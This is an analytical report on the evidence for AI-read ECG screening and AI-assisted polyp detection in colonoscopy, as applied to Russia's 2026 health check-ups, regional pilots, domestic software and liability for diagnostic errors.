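A positive predictive value of 16% may be acceptable for a first test. Before the ECG, each person had a 1 in 50 chance of having a weak heart. After a warning the chance is about 1 in 6, which many doctors would think worth a scan, and after a clear result it is about 1 in 440. At the national cost norm, 11,600 ultrasound scans would be cheap, at 8.6 million roubles, or about 4,800 roubles for each ill person found. The problem is specialists' time, because if each scan took half an hour, they would take 5,800 hours, more than three specialists' working years.

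Nationwide, the planned check-ups might include 51 million ECGs, and following up every warning would take nearly 6 million scans. That is about a third of the heart and vascular ultrasound scans that the national plan appears to provide for. The share was 14% in the Stavropol example, which assumed fewer false alarms.

People aged 40 and over can also have an ECG every year, and if the software wrongly flags a healthy person one year, it will probably do so again the next. A clinic would need a way to record that a person's scan was clear, or it would keep sending the same people back for scans.

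### Should doctors screen people who feel well?

The best argument for using AI at check-ups is that it uses an ECG the patient has already had, so it requires no extra appointment or electrodes, and the software costs little per recording. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* calls this opportunistic screening and compares it to radiologists checking a whole scan rather than only the organ the doctor asked about. A weak heart often causes no symptoms at first, and drugs can slow the disease.

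Finding atrial fibrillation can help because the patient may need an anticoagulant to prevent a stroke and may also have other heart problems. Swedish researchers reported in April 2026 that heart failure was common in people whose atrial fibrillation was found by screening at age 75 or 76, according to Cardiac Rhythm News' *Heart failure found to be common in people with AF* (2026).

Earlier diagnosis has often produced disappointing results. In Britain, the AMALFI trial enrolled 5,040 older people at raised risk of stroke and posted half of them a patch that recorded their heart rhythm for 14 days. The participants' average age was 78, so they had much more to gain than most people at a Russian check-up. The American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025) reports that the patches led to only a modest increase in diagnoses and treatment. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) added that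 in half of the cases the patches found, atrial fibrillation was present for little of the recording time, and that ordinary care found more cases than expected. It is unclear how much patients with such brief episodes benefit from anticoagulants, which still carry a risk of bleeding.

DANCAVAS 2, a trial of much broader heart screening, included 31,268 men aged 60 to 64. Researchers invited about a fifth of them to tests including a CT scan. About 63% of the invited men came, but the invitation did not significantly reduce deaths, according to the College's *DANCAVAS 2 and ABC-AF Trials Explore Personalized Treatments For CV Prevention* (2025). The trial did not use AI to read ECGs, so it cannot rule out a benefit from doing so, but its result makes it harder to assume that finding heart disease early will save lives.

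AI screening would probably add more scans at check-ups than it did in EAGLE or the Taiwanese hospital, where, as supporters often point out, the number did not noticeably increase. In both trials, doctors were already scanning 17 to 18% of patients without AI, so they could shift scans from low-risk to high-risk patients. Healthy people at a check-up get far fewer scans to begin with, so most scans that follow a warning would be additional.

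There is therefore a good case for AI screening of people who are fairly likely to be ill, but a weak one for screening healthy adults in their late thirties and forties. A sensible compromise would be to run the software on everyone's ECG to identify visible disorders, which the doctor can check on the spot, but to predict hidden disease only in people at higher risk. *An artificial intelligence model demonstrates the potential for improving the efficiency* (Xi, 2026) describes a model that uses health records to choose whom to screen. If this selection raised the share of ill people among those screened from 2% to 10%, half of the warnings would be correct. Russia could build on Webiomed, which is already in use, to try this approach.

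### Russian ECG software

Several Russian groups are developing AI for ECGs. The best documented is the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS). Its *EcgHub* consists of neural networks that predict whether an ECG shows particular disorders and a system in which doctors label recordings to train the networks further. The institute also produced Diagnostic Software for Neural-Network ECG Classification, a program whose operator's manual dates from 2023.

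At Sechenov University, Antipova, Dolmatova and colleagues (2025) are developing CORINTEL.TECH, which analyses and annotates 12-lead ECGs. They hope it will make diagnosis faster and more accurate and help train medical staff. These are the project's aims rather than results from clinics.

It is unconfirmed whether Roszdravnadzor has registered any of these programs, but this could be checked in its public register. There are probably few registered ECG products. K-Sky counts more than 70 specialised developers of medical AI in Russia, but only 52 devices had been registered by the end of 2025. If three quarters of those read images, only about 13 were for ECGs, patient records and everything else.

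No published clinical validation of these programs on Russian patients could be confirmed either. A 2022 guide to the institute's ECG system shows users how to load PTB-XL, a public collection of German recordings, and set atrial fibrillation as the target. Using a public dataset is a normal way to develop and demonstrate software, but it does not show how well the system works with the recorders, electrodes and patients of a Russian district clinic.

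The example also suggests that the institute's software identifies disorders a cardiologist can see on the trace. If so, EAGLE and the Taiwanese mortality trial provide little evidence about it, because they tested predictions that a cardiologist cannot make from the trace. A more relevant test would compare the software's readings of several thousand ECGs from Russian check-ups with those of the rule-based program already in the machine and those of cardiologists who had not seen the software's answers. This test would be needed even if the software were registered, because the mammography program that failed its first two accuracy tests in Moscow was registered too.

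## How AI assists colonoscopy and what trials have found

Colonoscopy software has to help during the examination. A doctor can review an ECG the next day, but an adenoma missed during a colonoscopy will go unseen until the next one, which may be years away. Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, cite an adenoma miss rate of 26%, based on studies in which doctors examined the same people twice.

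Polyps are small growths on the bowel lining. Adenomas are one kind, and hyperplastic polyps, which are nearly always harmless, are another. Sessile serrated lesions are flat and hard to see, and they can turn into cancer. Most colonoscopy software does computer-aided detection, which means it marks suspected polyps on the live video and leaves the rest to the doctor.

### From video to box

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* explains that developers train a neural network on large collections of colonoscopy images and video in which people have marked the polyps. During a colonoscopy, the network analyzes the video one frame at a time. If the endoscope produces 25 frames a second, the software has 40 milliseconds for each. It picks out areas that might be polyps, gives each a score, and draws a box on the screen around any area that scores above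 a threshold. Some products also make a sound. The doctor then looks again, perhaps after rinsing the bowel wall, and decides whether there is anything to remove.

A colonoscopy has so many frames that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Doctors in the trials spent about ten minutes drawing the tube back, or about 15,000 frames of video. Software that wrongly marked 1% of them would put a false box in about 150 frames. Developers can reduce the flicker of false boxes by showing a box only when the same spot scores highly in several frames in a row, but the software may then miss a growth that is in view for only a moment.

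When the software draws a box around a bubble or a scrap of stool, a doctor can usually dismiss it at once. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments and devices to use, agrees. But its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) notes that few studies have counted false alarms and that some endoscopists find the software distracting. In *The AI in the room*, published by ASGBI, a British and Irish association of surgeons, a surgeon recalls a flash of irritation when the software first marked a flat growth that the surgeon had just passed over.

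### Judging whether a growth is dangerous

Some products also classify the type of polyp the doctor has found. This is a separate task from detection, and software that detects polyps well can still classify them poorly.

AI that could reliably judge a polyp's type during colonoscopy would be useful, because doctors now remove nearly every polyp they see and send it to a laboratory. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* cites an estimate that they have to remove more than 2,000 tiny polyps to prevent one cancer. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) accepts leaving polyps of up to 5 mm in the last part of the bowel if the judgement reaches 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. At 90% sensitivity, a doctor would leave 10 of every 100 tiny adenomas in place, which is tolerable only because so few of them ever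 become dangerous.

The evidence so far is thin. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, found nine studies in which doctors used such software during live examinations. The software improved on the doctor's judgement in some studies, but made no clear difference or made it worse in others. Several studies counted sessile serrated lesions as harmless, which is a serious flaw when the software is meant to tell doctors what can safely be left in place. NICE, which used this review, allows the software to be used for this purpose only in research.

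### What the camera does not show

Detection software that only draws boxes around polyps can't help when a polyp never appears on the screen. *Computer-Aided Colon Polyp Detection on High Resolution Colonoscopy Using Transfer Learning Techniques* lists the usual reasons this happens: the patient's bowel is not clean, the doctor has not inflated it enough, or the polyp is behind a fold or a bend. Better bowel preparation and a more careful doctor can solve these problems.

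The EndoCuff is an attachment for the tip of the endoscope, with soft projections that flatten the folds of the colon. In trials, doctors who used both the EndoCuff and AI found adenomas in 13% more patients than doctors who used AI alone, and withdrew the endoscope about 50 seconds faster, according to *Integration of Endocuff‐Assisted and Computer‐Aided Colonoscopy*. The difference in detection suggests that folds hide some adenomas from doctors who use AI alone.

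### What the trials found

Researchers usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Wang and colleagues published one of the first randomised trials in 2019. Doctors at a Chinese hospital found adenomas in 29.1% of patients when they used AI (152 of 522) and 20.3% when they did not (109 of 536). *Gastrointestinal Tract Polyp Detection, Tracking, and Surveillance* reports that the average number of adenomas found per patient was 0.53 with AI and 0.31 without it. In a 2020 trial by Repici and colleagues at three Italian centres, the detection rate was 54.8% with AI (187 of 341 patients) and 40.4% without it (139 of 344).

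Results from later trials have varied more. Shinozaki and colleagues list 48 of these trials, with 38,986 patients. In 42, doctors found adenomas in a larger share of patients when they used AI, though the gain was often smaller than in the early trials. In the largest, from Spain, the detection rate was 64.2% with AI and 61.8% without. In a Japanese trial published in 2025, the rate was slightly lower with AI (50.7%) than without (54.5%). Results also differ by product. The most dependable estimates are for three widely sold systems, which raised the detection rate by 15% (GI Genius), 18% (CAD EYE) and 26% (ENDO-AID).

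ESGE's position statement, *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed, Antonelli and colleagues, 2025), gives pooled results from 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients. The table shows these results converted to patients per 1,000 colonoscopies.

| Patients in whom doctors found at least one | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
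|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma | 367 | 447 | 80 more |
| Advanced growth | 115 | 127 | 12 more |
| Harmless polyp | 288 | 340 | 52 more |

Advanced growths are adenomas or serrated lesions that are large, usually 10 mm or more, or that show changes under the microscope that bring them closer to cancer. They matter most, but the estimate for them is the least certain. The trials' combined risk ratio implies that AI helps find advanced growths in about 18 more patients per 1,000, rather than 12, with a range from 2 to 37. For harmless polyps, the same method gives about 32 more patients per 1,000.

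The gain is therefore mostly in smaller adenomas. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection systems for adenomas during colonoscopy*, compared products one by one across 21 trials and found no significant increase in advanced adenomas or serrated lesions for any of them. This is weak evidence against AI because a trial would need roughly 23,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 115 to 127 per 1,000, and no trial has been close to that size. Doctors may also miss few large adenomas without AI, which would leave few for the software to find.

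The best result for AI comes from trials in which doctors examined the same patients twice. The software cut the share of adenomas missed on the first examination from 35% to 16%. Balanin said in July that AI would make errors less likely, and the trials support his claim for missed adenomas.

The trials do not support the claim that AI will speed up diagnosis, at least for the examination itself. Bretthauer and colleagues report that withdrawing the tube takes half a minute longer on average with AI. Downes and colleagues report that the whole procedure takes up to a minute and a half longer, depending on the product. Some of the extra time is presumably spent looking at the boxes the software draws and removing what the doctor finds.

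The doctors in almost all these trials knew when the software was on, and they may have looked harder than usual because they knew researchers were counting the adenomas they found. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that gains have been smaller in everyday practice than in trials.

### Why more adenomas need not mean fewer deaths

Before AI came into use, researchers found that patients of doctors with high adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer in the years after a colonoscopy. The case for AI rests on this link. Shinozaki and colleagues cite the usual rule that each additional percentage point in the detection rate is associated with 3% fewer such cancers. If this rule held for AI, a gain of 8 points would mean about 22% fewer (0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78).

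The experts who advised NICE doubted that the rule carries over. Doctors with high detection rates in those older studies probably had better technique, washed the bowel more thoroughly and looked behind more folds. They saw more of the bowel wall, so they found more growths of every size, including dangerous ones. AI raises the detection rate without showing any more of the wall, so a higher rate may not mean that doctors are finding more of the dangerous growths.

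The size of the extra adenomas also matters. One of NICE's experts said that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm develop into cancer. At that rate, removing 1,000 of them would prevent less than one cancer, and some patients would have died of something else before it appeared. Removing small adenomas still has some value because larger ones start out small, but a doctor often gets another chance to find a missed one at the next examination.

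Nobody has yet directly measured how AI-assisted colonoscopy affects deaths from bowel cancer, so European researchers used a computer model to estimate the effect over ten years for people in their sixties. In the model, 15 of every 10,000 people died of bowel cancer after colonoscopy without AI, compared with 13 with it. A trial would need more than a million people to reliably detect a difference this small. A trial that counted cancer cases instead of deaths would need about 200,000, which is difficult but conceivable.

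*Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2025) reports the model's results for cancer. Among 100,000 people who went straight to a screening colonoscopy, 824 developed bowel cancer without AI and 713 with it. That is 111 fewer, but the uncertainty ranges from 430 fewer to 210 more. With AI, another 6,366 people would need follow-up colonoscopies because their doctors had found something, or about 57 for every cancer prevented. The model also depends on the older link between detection and cancer, so if NICE's experts are right, the estimate of 111 is too optimistic.

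### Why guideline panels disagree

In March 2025, three panels published advice based on this model and largely the same trials. ESGE weakly recommended AI for people having a colonoscopy for screening or to follow up earlier polyps. A panel convened with the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, weakly recommended against routine use. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation.

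None of the panels disputed that AI helps doctors find more adenomas, but they disagreed about whether a small and uncertain reduction in cancer is worth more follow-up examinations, more removals of harmless polyps and more worry. ESGE's experts split 13 to 6, and the majority thought that most well-informed patients who had already agreed to a colonoscopy would want the software. The *BMJ* guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik, Helsingen and colleagues, 2025), gave more weight to burdens likely to affect many people. Both panels were guessing to some extent what patients want, because the *BMJ* panel looked for studies of patients' views on AI in colonoscopy and found none.

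The makeup of the panels may also have affected their recommendations. *Same evidence but different recommendations*, a commentary on the three guidelines, points out that ESGE's panel had only clinicians, while the *BMJ* panel also included patients and specialists in research methods. The American panel had clinicians and methods specialists but no patients. Endoscopists work to avoid missing polyps, so they understandably value a tool that finds more of them, but a patient may think more about having to take the laxative again for another colonoscopy in three years.

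The American panel made no recommendation for or against the software because the evidence on cancer and deaths was so weak. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* adds that the panel plans to revisit the question because the software is likely to improve with further training. This is reasonable, since many of the trials tested versions that are now several years old.

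In March 2026, NICE considered whether the health service should pay for these products. It allowed hospitals to use six of them for four years, on condition that the companies collect evidence on the size and type of the adenomas found and on later cancers. NICE can withdraw its approval if they don't. Its economists estimated that the products were good value, but gave each one only about a 50% chance of being so.

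NICE's approach looks the most sensible for a health service. Hospitals get a tool that probably does some good, and after four years the country should know more about how much good it does. The Russian Programme for 2026 also allows for the cost of AI in colonoscopy, but it has no provision for collecting evidence of the benefit.

### Do doctors lose the skill?

A doctor who gets used to waiting for AI to mark polyps may look less carefully without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether this happens at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

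*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). That is 60 fewer patients per 1,000, with a statistical margin of 16 to 105 fewer. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

If the loss is real, it is nearly as large as the average gain from AI. Suppose a hospital has two equally busy endoscopy rooms and buys AI software for one. If doctors find 80 more patients with adenomas per 1,000 in the room with AI and 60 fewer per 1,000 in the other, the hospital gains only 10 per 1,000 overall.

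The study is too weak to establish this, though. Budzyń and colleagues did not assign anyone at random, and the later patients may have been healthier or different in ways the records do not show. The doctors had also used AI for three months at most, a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. A February 2026 editorial, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, also urges caution but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave. NICE's committee considered studies of this kind, including a British one that followed doctors before, during and after the use of AI, and decided it could draw no strong conclusion from them.

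The most useful evidence on this question so far comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
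|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI software helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it, but it did not help the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. The inexperienced doctors' first and last figures differed, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, so the software did not seem to teach them anything lasting.

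Pedersen and colleagues have not refuted the Polish result. Their margin of uncertainty for experienced doctors allows for a drop of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, a range that includes the smaller losses compatible with the Polish data. They also left out polyps under 5 mm, where the effects of less careful looking would probably show first. A loss as large as the Polish average now looks less likely, but a smaller one is quite possible. A hospital can guard against it cheaply by having doctors do some examinations with the software off and tracking their detection rates.

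### Colonoscopy in Russian screening

Russia's health check-up starts with a laboratory test for hidden blood in the stool, whereas the United States and Germany invite healthy people straight to a colonoscopy. Under the Health Ministry's 2021 order, people aged 40 to 64 can have the test every two years and people aged 65 to 75 every year. If it finds blood, the patient goes on to the second stage, where a surgeon or a bowel specialist can order a colonoscopy. Other people have a colonoscopy outside the check-up because of symptoms such as bleeding.

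Hassan and colleagues modelled this order of tests separately and found 5,820 cancers per 100,000 people without AI and 5,770 with it. The reduction of 50 is less than half that in people who went straight to colonoscopy. Many people with blood in their stool probably already have a cancer or a large adenoma, which a doctor will see without AI. AI also adds far fewer people to follow-up, about 819, or 16 for each cancer prevented instead of 57. Both estimates are very uncertain, but the balance of benefit and burden may be better for Russia than the figures for direct colonoscopy suggest.

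A trial in Taiwan, where screening also starts with a stool test, had less encouraging results. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 1,356 people at hospitals where doctors already found many adenomas. AI significantly improved adenoma detection only among those with a positive stool test, and the additional adenomas were tiny. Under American guidelines, these findings would still have brought patients back sooner for another colonoscopy.

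Whether Russian patients would gain more depends on how good their doctors are without AI. The Norwegian result suggests that the software helps doctors most while they are still learning, although NICE found the evidence on experience mixed. If the Norwegian result is typical, the software would be most useful in a district hospital with a newly trained endoscopist. Each examination would also cost the most there, according to the estimates for Stavropol.

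AI does not perform colonoscopies, so the number of endoscopists limits what it can achieve. The national plan for 2026 includes 5.2 million diagnostic endoscopies. If a third of them are colonoscopies, that is about 1.7 million. If 20 million people took the stool test in a year and 5% tested positive, one million would need a colonoscopy. That is well over half of the planned number, and the rest would have to cover everyone with symptoms or earlier polyps. The one-third share, the 20 million tests and the 5% rate are assumptions, not Russian statistics, but they suggest that a serious screening programme would soon run short of endoscopists.

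However, a shortage of endoscopists is not a reason to refuse the software. At half a minute per colonoscopy, using it in 1,000 colonoscopies would take about nine hours of a doctor's time and, on the pooled figures, reveal adenomas in 80 more patients. In those nine hours, the doctor could instead examine perhaps 18 new patients with positive stool tests, about half of whom would have an adenoma. Examining new patients is more valuable, since some will have a large adenoma or an early cancer that nobody would otherwise find, but the software takes little time away from them.

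If doctors find adenomas in half of these patients, examining 160 more people without AI would find as many additional cases as adding AI to 1,000 examinations, and more of those cases would be dangerous. A region that can fund only AI software or the training of another endoscopist should probably choose the training.

### Russian software

Russian hospitals can use ArtInCol, a domestic product that Roszdravnadzor registered in 2024, according to GxP News' *Russian authorities approved AI assistant to detect tumors during colonoscopy* (2024). The Ryzhikh centre in Moscow, the Health Ministry's national institute for bowel disease, began developing it with the company Alnisoft in 2022. It highlights suspected growths in real time. Alnisoft's *AI-Powered End-to-End Colonoscopy Automation* describes it as compatible with endoscopes from Olympus, Pentax and Fujifilm, so many hospitals could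 add it to equipment they already have. ArtInCol also records each examination, which could help a head of department check how carefully doctors work.

The published accounts of ArtInCol come mostly from the people who made it. Mtvralashvili, Shakhmatov, Likutov and colleagues (2023) described the algorithm in *An Algorithm Based on Artificial Intelligence for a Decision-Support System in Colonoscopy*. Most of them worked at the Ryzhikh centre, and one, Darya Suslova, heads medical AI at Alnisoft. Suslova's *Modern Approaches to Computerising the Endoscopy Department* presents the product as a way to avoid missed growths and the cancers that result. Three doctors at the centre, Achkasov, Likutov and Shakhmatov, reported on ArtInCol in a 2024 presentation, *The Development of an AI Assistant for Colonoscopy and Experience of Using It*.

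None of the 48 randomised trials that Shinozaki and colleagues found tested ArtInCol, and none took place in Russia. Because products differ so much, the pooled gain of 80 patients per 1,000 may not apply to ArtInCol, which could perform as well as GI Genius or no better than an unaided doctor.

Some Russian hospitals have developed or chosen their own systems. The regional cancer centre in Chelyabinsk presented its own software in *Trial Development and Introduction of Artificial Intelligence for Diagnosing Bowel Growths* (2023). The regional cancer hospital in Yaroslavl uses Discovery, a system from the Japanese company Pentax, as Zavyalov and Kashin (2023) describe in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Detecting Colorectal Polyps*. The evidence for Discovery is weaker than for some similar products. In its randomised trial, doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with it and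 37.7% without it, and NICE did not include it among the products that English hospitals may use routinely while they gather evidence.

A proper test of ArtInCol would not be hard to arrange. Researchers would need about 1,200 patients to detect a gain as large as the pooled estimate, and the Ryzhikh centre alone treats more than 13,500 people a year. District hospitals would be a better place for the test, because a national centre has some of the country's best endoscopists, and the Norwegian doctors with the most experience gained nothing from AI.

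## Regional use, training and responsibility for errors in 2026

Some Russian clinics were already using AI on ECGs and in colonoscopy when Balanin announced the extension in July 2026. In May, software in Tatarstan, a Volga republic of about 4 million people, was processing about 10,000 ECGs a day, according to Tatar-inform's *AI Detects About 600 Heart Disorders a Day in Tatarstan*. A hospital in Podolsk, near Moscow, had used AI in more than 250 colonoscopies by April, according to 360.ru's *A Hospital in Podolsk Has Performed over 250 Colonoscopies with AI*. The other cases in the table involve pilots or new equipment.

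| Place | Examination | Stage reached | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatarstan | ECG | Routine use | About 10,000 ECGs a day |
| Kirov and Tambov regions | ECG | Pilot of Tatarstan's system | Unknown |
| Polyclinic No. 1, Astrakhan | ECG | New machines in place by July 2026 | Unknown |
| Podolsk hospital | Colonoscopy | Use in one hospital | Over 250 from January to April 2026 |

### ECG

Tatarstan's system, the Unified Cardiologist, links more than 2,500 ECG machines, from those in large hospitals to those in village health posts, which usually have a paramedic and no doctor. The paramedic records the ECG, the software flags life-threatening abnormalities for a specialist, and a cardiologist can advise remotely. This may be the best use of ECG software in Russia, because a village patient might otherwise wait a long time for anyone qualified to read the trace.

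The republic's health ministry says that AI detects about 600 disorders a day. If these are warnings that no cardiologist has confirmed, most of them could be wrong. If the software has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, only about 106 of 600 warnings from 10,000 ECGs would be correct. With the same sensitivity and 99% specificity, about 506 would be correct. The ministry would need to publish the number of warnings that cardiologists confirmed.

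Tatarstan's own figures suggest that few of the findings involve new patients. Six hundred findings a day comes to 150,000 over a year of 250 working days, while the republic has put 82,000 people with disorders under regular follow-up since 2016. Many findings probably concern people whose doctors already knew about the disease, or who had several ECGs. Tatarstan was also building this system years before AI for ECGs entered the cost norms, so its success is weak evidence of whether the norms work.

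The software needs a digital recording, and Tatarstan did not plan to finish moving all its clinics to digital machines until 2026. *Kazanskiye Vedomosti* reported that Elena Demyanova, the republic's first deputy health minister, said digital ECGs open the way to AI that gives early warning of strokes and similar emergencies. That sounds like a future plan, and the AI now in use probably looks for disorders that a cardiologist could see on the trace. Regions with older machines will have to replace them before they can use the software, and the AI allowance in the price of a check-up is far too small to cover that.

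Polyclinic No. 1 in Astrakhan has installed digital ECG machines "with artificial intelligence", ABN24 reported on 8 July. A seller could use that phrase for a neural network or for the kind of rule-based program that has come with ECG machines for decades. It is too early to treat the installation as evidence that patients get better readings.

### Colonoscopy

Doctors in Podolsk found eight cancers in their 250 AI-assisted colonoscopies, or about 3%. They would probably have seen most of these without help, since cancers are usually larger than the growths that doctors overlook. Comparing the hospital's adenoma detection rates before and after January would better show whether the software helped. If it did as well as the products in the pooled trials, it helped the doctors find adenomas in about 20 patients who would otherwise have received a clear result.

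The software is Russian and works with endoscopes from different makers, so it could be ArtInCol. At the pace of the first months, the hospital would do perhaps 900 AI-assisted colonoscopies a year. That is about one in 2,000 of all colonoscopies in Russia, based on the earlier rough estimate of 1.7 million. The regional authorities were still considering extending the software to other hospitals.

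On 26 November, Health Minister Murashko told Vesti that AI in endoscopy was not yet used everywhere but had begun to spread. An application that shows ambulance crews a patient's records on a tablet was more widely used. Murashko also said that AI in endoscopy had worked very well and found more suspicious areas that need a biopsy, RIA Novosti reported. The trials support his claim that AI finds more, although many of the extra growths are small or harmless.

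In March, deputy minister Vankov had given a more optimistic account, listing digital ECGs and colonoscopies among the examinations for which AI was widely used, according to Rambler. The minister's later account is more believable, because officials have little reason to understate their own progress. The regions still use AI mainly to read scans and X-rays. In September, Yaroslavl region had four AI products reading CT scans, mammograms and other images, according to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*.

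New colonoscopy products are also appearing, including Polyptron.AI. Its developers trained it on 46,103 images from almost 2,000 examinations, and its technical documents give a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 87.3%, Pravda.ru reported. Its sensitivity for growths under 10 mm is higher, at 93.8%, which is odd because large growths are easier to see. The program requires a bowel cleanliness score of 8 or 9 out of 9, while doctors commonly accept a 6. A hospital would therefore want to know how it performs on ordinary patients, including those who did not finish the laxative.

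### The president's instructions

On 6 April 2026 the Kremlin published a list of instructions from President Putin's February meeting with the government. One instruction was for the government and the regions to bring AI into medical practice, with Moscow's participation, including for analysing data and laboratory results. According to Vesti, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin and the heads of the regions are responsible, and the first report is due on 1 June, with further reports every six months. www1.ru gives a deadline of 1 December, which fits this schedule because a half-yearly report would be due then.

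A second report to the president was due on the same day. In October Putin told the government and the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a state-founded body that promotes new projects, to consider helping one company, Medical Screening Systems, spread its AI to more regions. RIA Novosti reports that the instruction mentions X-rays and CT scans. As of 5 December, there was no confirmation of whether the government had delivered either report. Such reports often stay unpublished.

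These instructions put pressure on regional governors, who are named as responsible for the results. But one instruction singles out laboratory tests and the other X-rays and CT, so a governor can comply without introducing AI for ECG or colonoscopy. A useful report to the president would give the number of patients whose treatment changed because of AI, but under the existing quota, regions are more likely to count AI products.

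### Plans for 2027

The Health Ministry's summary of its draft Programme for 2027 to 2029, which the news agency Prime reported in October, does not list AI among the changes. Whether the draft keeps the 2026 wording on ECG and colonoscopy is unconfirmed, but nothing in officials' statements suggests that the ministry wants to remove it. The government approved the last two Programmes in the final week of December, so the text could still change.

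The draft would raise planned OMS spending from 24,900 to 27,500 roubles per insured person, about 10%, according to Kommersant, although some kinds of care would get less. It would also require regions to justify any departure from the national cost norms to the ministry and the Fund, whether they wanted a lower norm for check-ups because their clinics had no AI or a higher one to buy better software.

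Combat veterans would get a new extended check-up in which doctors use a chest CT to measure calcium in the arteries of the heart, a sign of heart attack risk. The check-up does not specify the use of AI, but it could create work for it, because software can make this measurement automatically and chest CT is already on the list of examinations for which the norms allow for AI.

Balanin, the Fund's chairman, said little about AI in the autumn. In a November speech, he counted 12 key changes to the insurance system since 2022. *Komsomolskaya Pravda* (2026) gives remote monitoring of patients and a longer list of laboratory tests as examples. In October, he told the State Duma that the volume of CT and of heart and vascular ultrasound was growing by more than 14% in 2026, RIA Novosti reported. That figure may matter more for ECG software, because false alarms would use up 14% of ultrasound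 scans in the Stavropol example. A year's growth would just cover those scans, but clinics have already promised the extra ones to other patients.

### Training and trust

The ministry told regions to train doctors in AI in October 2024. In March 2026 Vankov said that not all doctors understood why they should use it, and that the ministry would run mass training during the year. It is unclear how many doctors have taken part.

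The content of the training matters as much as the number of doctors trained. A doctor can learn to open the software's result in ten minutes, but needs longer to learn that most warnings about a rare disease are false, or that a clear result does not rule the disease out. Doctors also need practice in overruling the software, because those in the Swedish ECG study often left its mistakes uncorrected. For colonoscopy, they need practice working without the software as well.

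About 41% of Russian doctors use AI regularly in their work, according to a poll by the professional network Doctors of the Russian Federation that Vedomosti reported in October. This includes 16% who use it daily or almost daily and 14% who use it several times a week. Another 28% had not tried it but might, 6% had tried it and stopped, and 25% had no plans to use it. The poll is a poor measure of how many doctors see an AI reading of an ECG, because the answers also cover generative models such as chatbots, and a doctor who uses one to draft a letter could count as a regular user.

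In a poll by the trade publication *Medvestnik*, which *Argumenty i Fakty* cites, just over 1% of doctors were ready to leave clinical decisions entirely to algorithms. A further 14.9% had a negative view of AI and 5.7% were categorically against it. Alexander Melerzanov, a doctor and researcher who uses neural networks every day, told the newspaper that the other 99% were right. His view is sensible, since the question was about full trust and no decision-support system has earned that. The fifth or so of doctors who dislike AI are a bigger obstacle for the ministry.

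Patients' views are harder to establish. Vesti reported that Murashko called their caution normal and, citing an article in an unnamed journal, said that young people judged medical AI more strictly than older people did. If so, trust may not grow by itself as a new generation of patients arrives. Murashko added that doctors must understand the technology first because they pass their attitude on to patients.

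Health Minister Murashko's main reassurance is that doctors systematically recheck the software's results and that Roszdravnadzor blocks a product if its reliability slips. Vesti quotes him as saying that products have already been blocked, and the suspension of Botkin.AI may be one of those cases. Rechecking catches false alarms, but not a disease that both the software and the doctor miss.

### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

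Officials and specialists agree that the doctor makes the final decision. Melerzanov said that Russian law does not allow a doctor to hand responsibility to a machine. Alexei Obraztsov, who runs an online medical laboratory, said in an article that RIAMO summarised in November that the clinic and the software maker also have duties. The clinic is responsible for choosing a registered product, connecting it properly, training its staff and supervising its use. The maker is responsible for defects in the program, any failure of the program to match its declared characteristics, and breaches of safety requirements.

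Suppose a man of 62 has an ECG at a check-up. The software reports no abnormality, the doctor signs the result, and six months later the man has a stroke. A cardiologist then finds atrial fibrillation on the old trace. The doctor is at fault because he should have examined the trace and noticed this before signing. Under Russia's Civil Code, an employer compensates for harm that an employee causes at work, so the patient would normally claim against the clinic.

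The clinic would struggle to make the software maker pay. If the maker declared a sensitivity of 90%, the program should miss 10 of every 100 ill people, and this man could be one of the 10. Proving that the program falls short of its declared accuracy requires testing it on many patients, as Moscow did with its mammography software, and a patient or a small district clinic has no means to do that. Doctors and clinics will probably bear the cost of most errors unless a regulator or a large city has already shown that a product is faulty.

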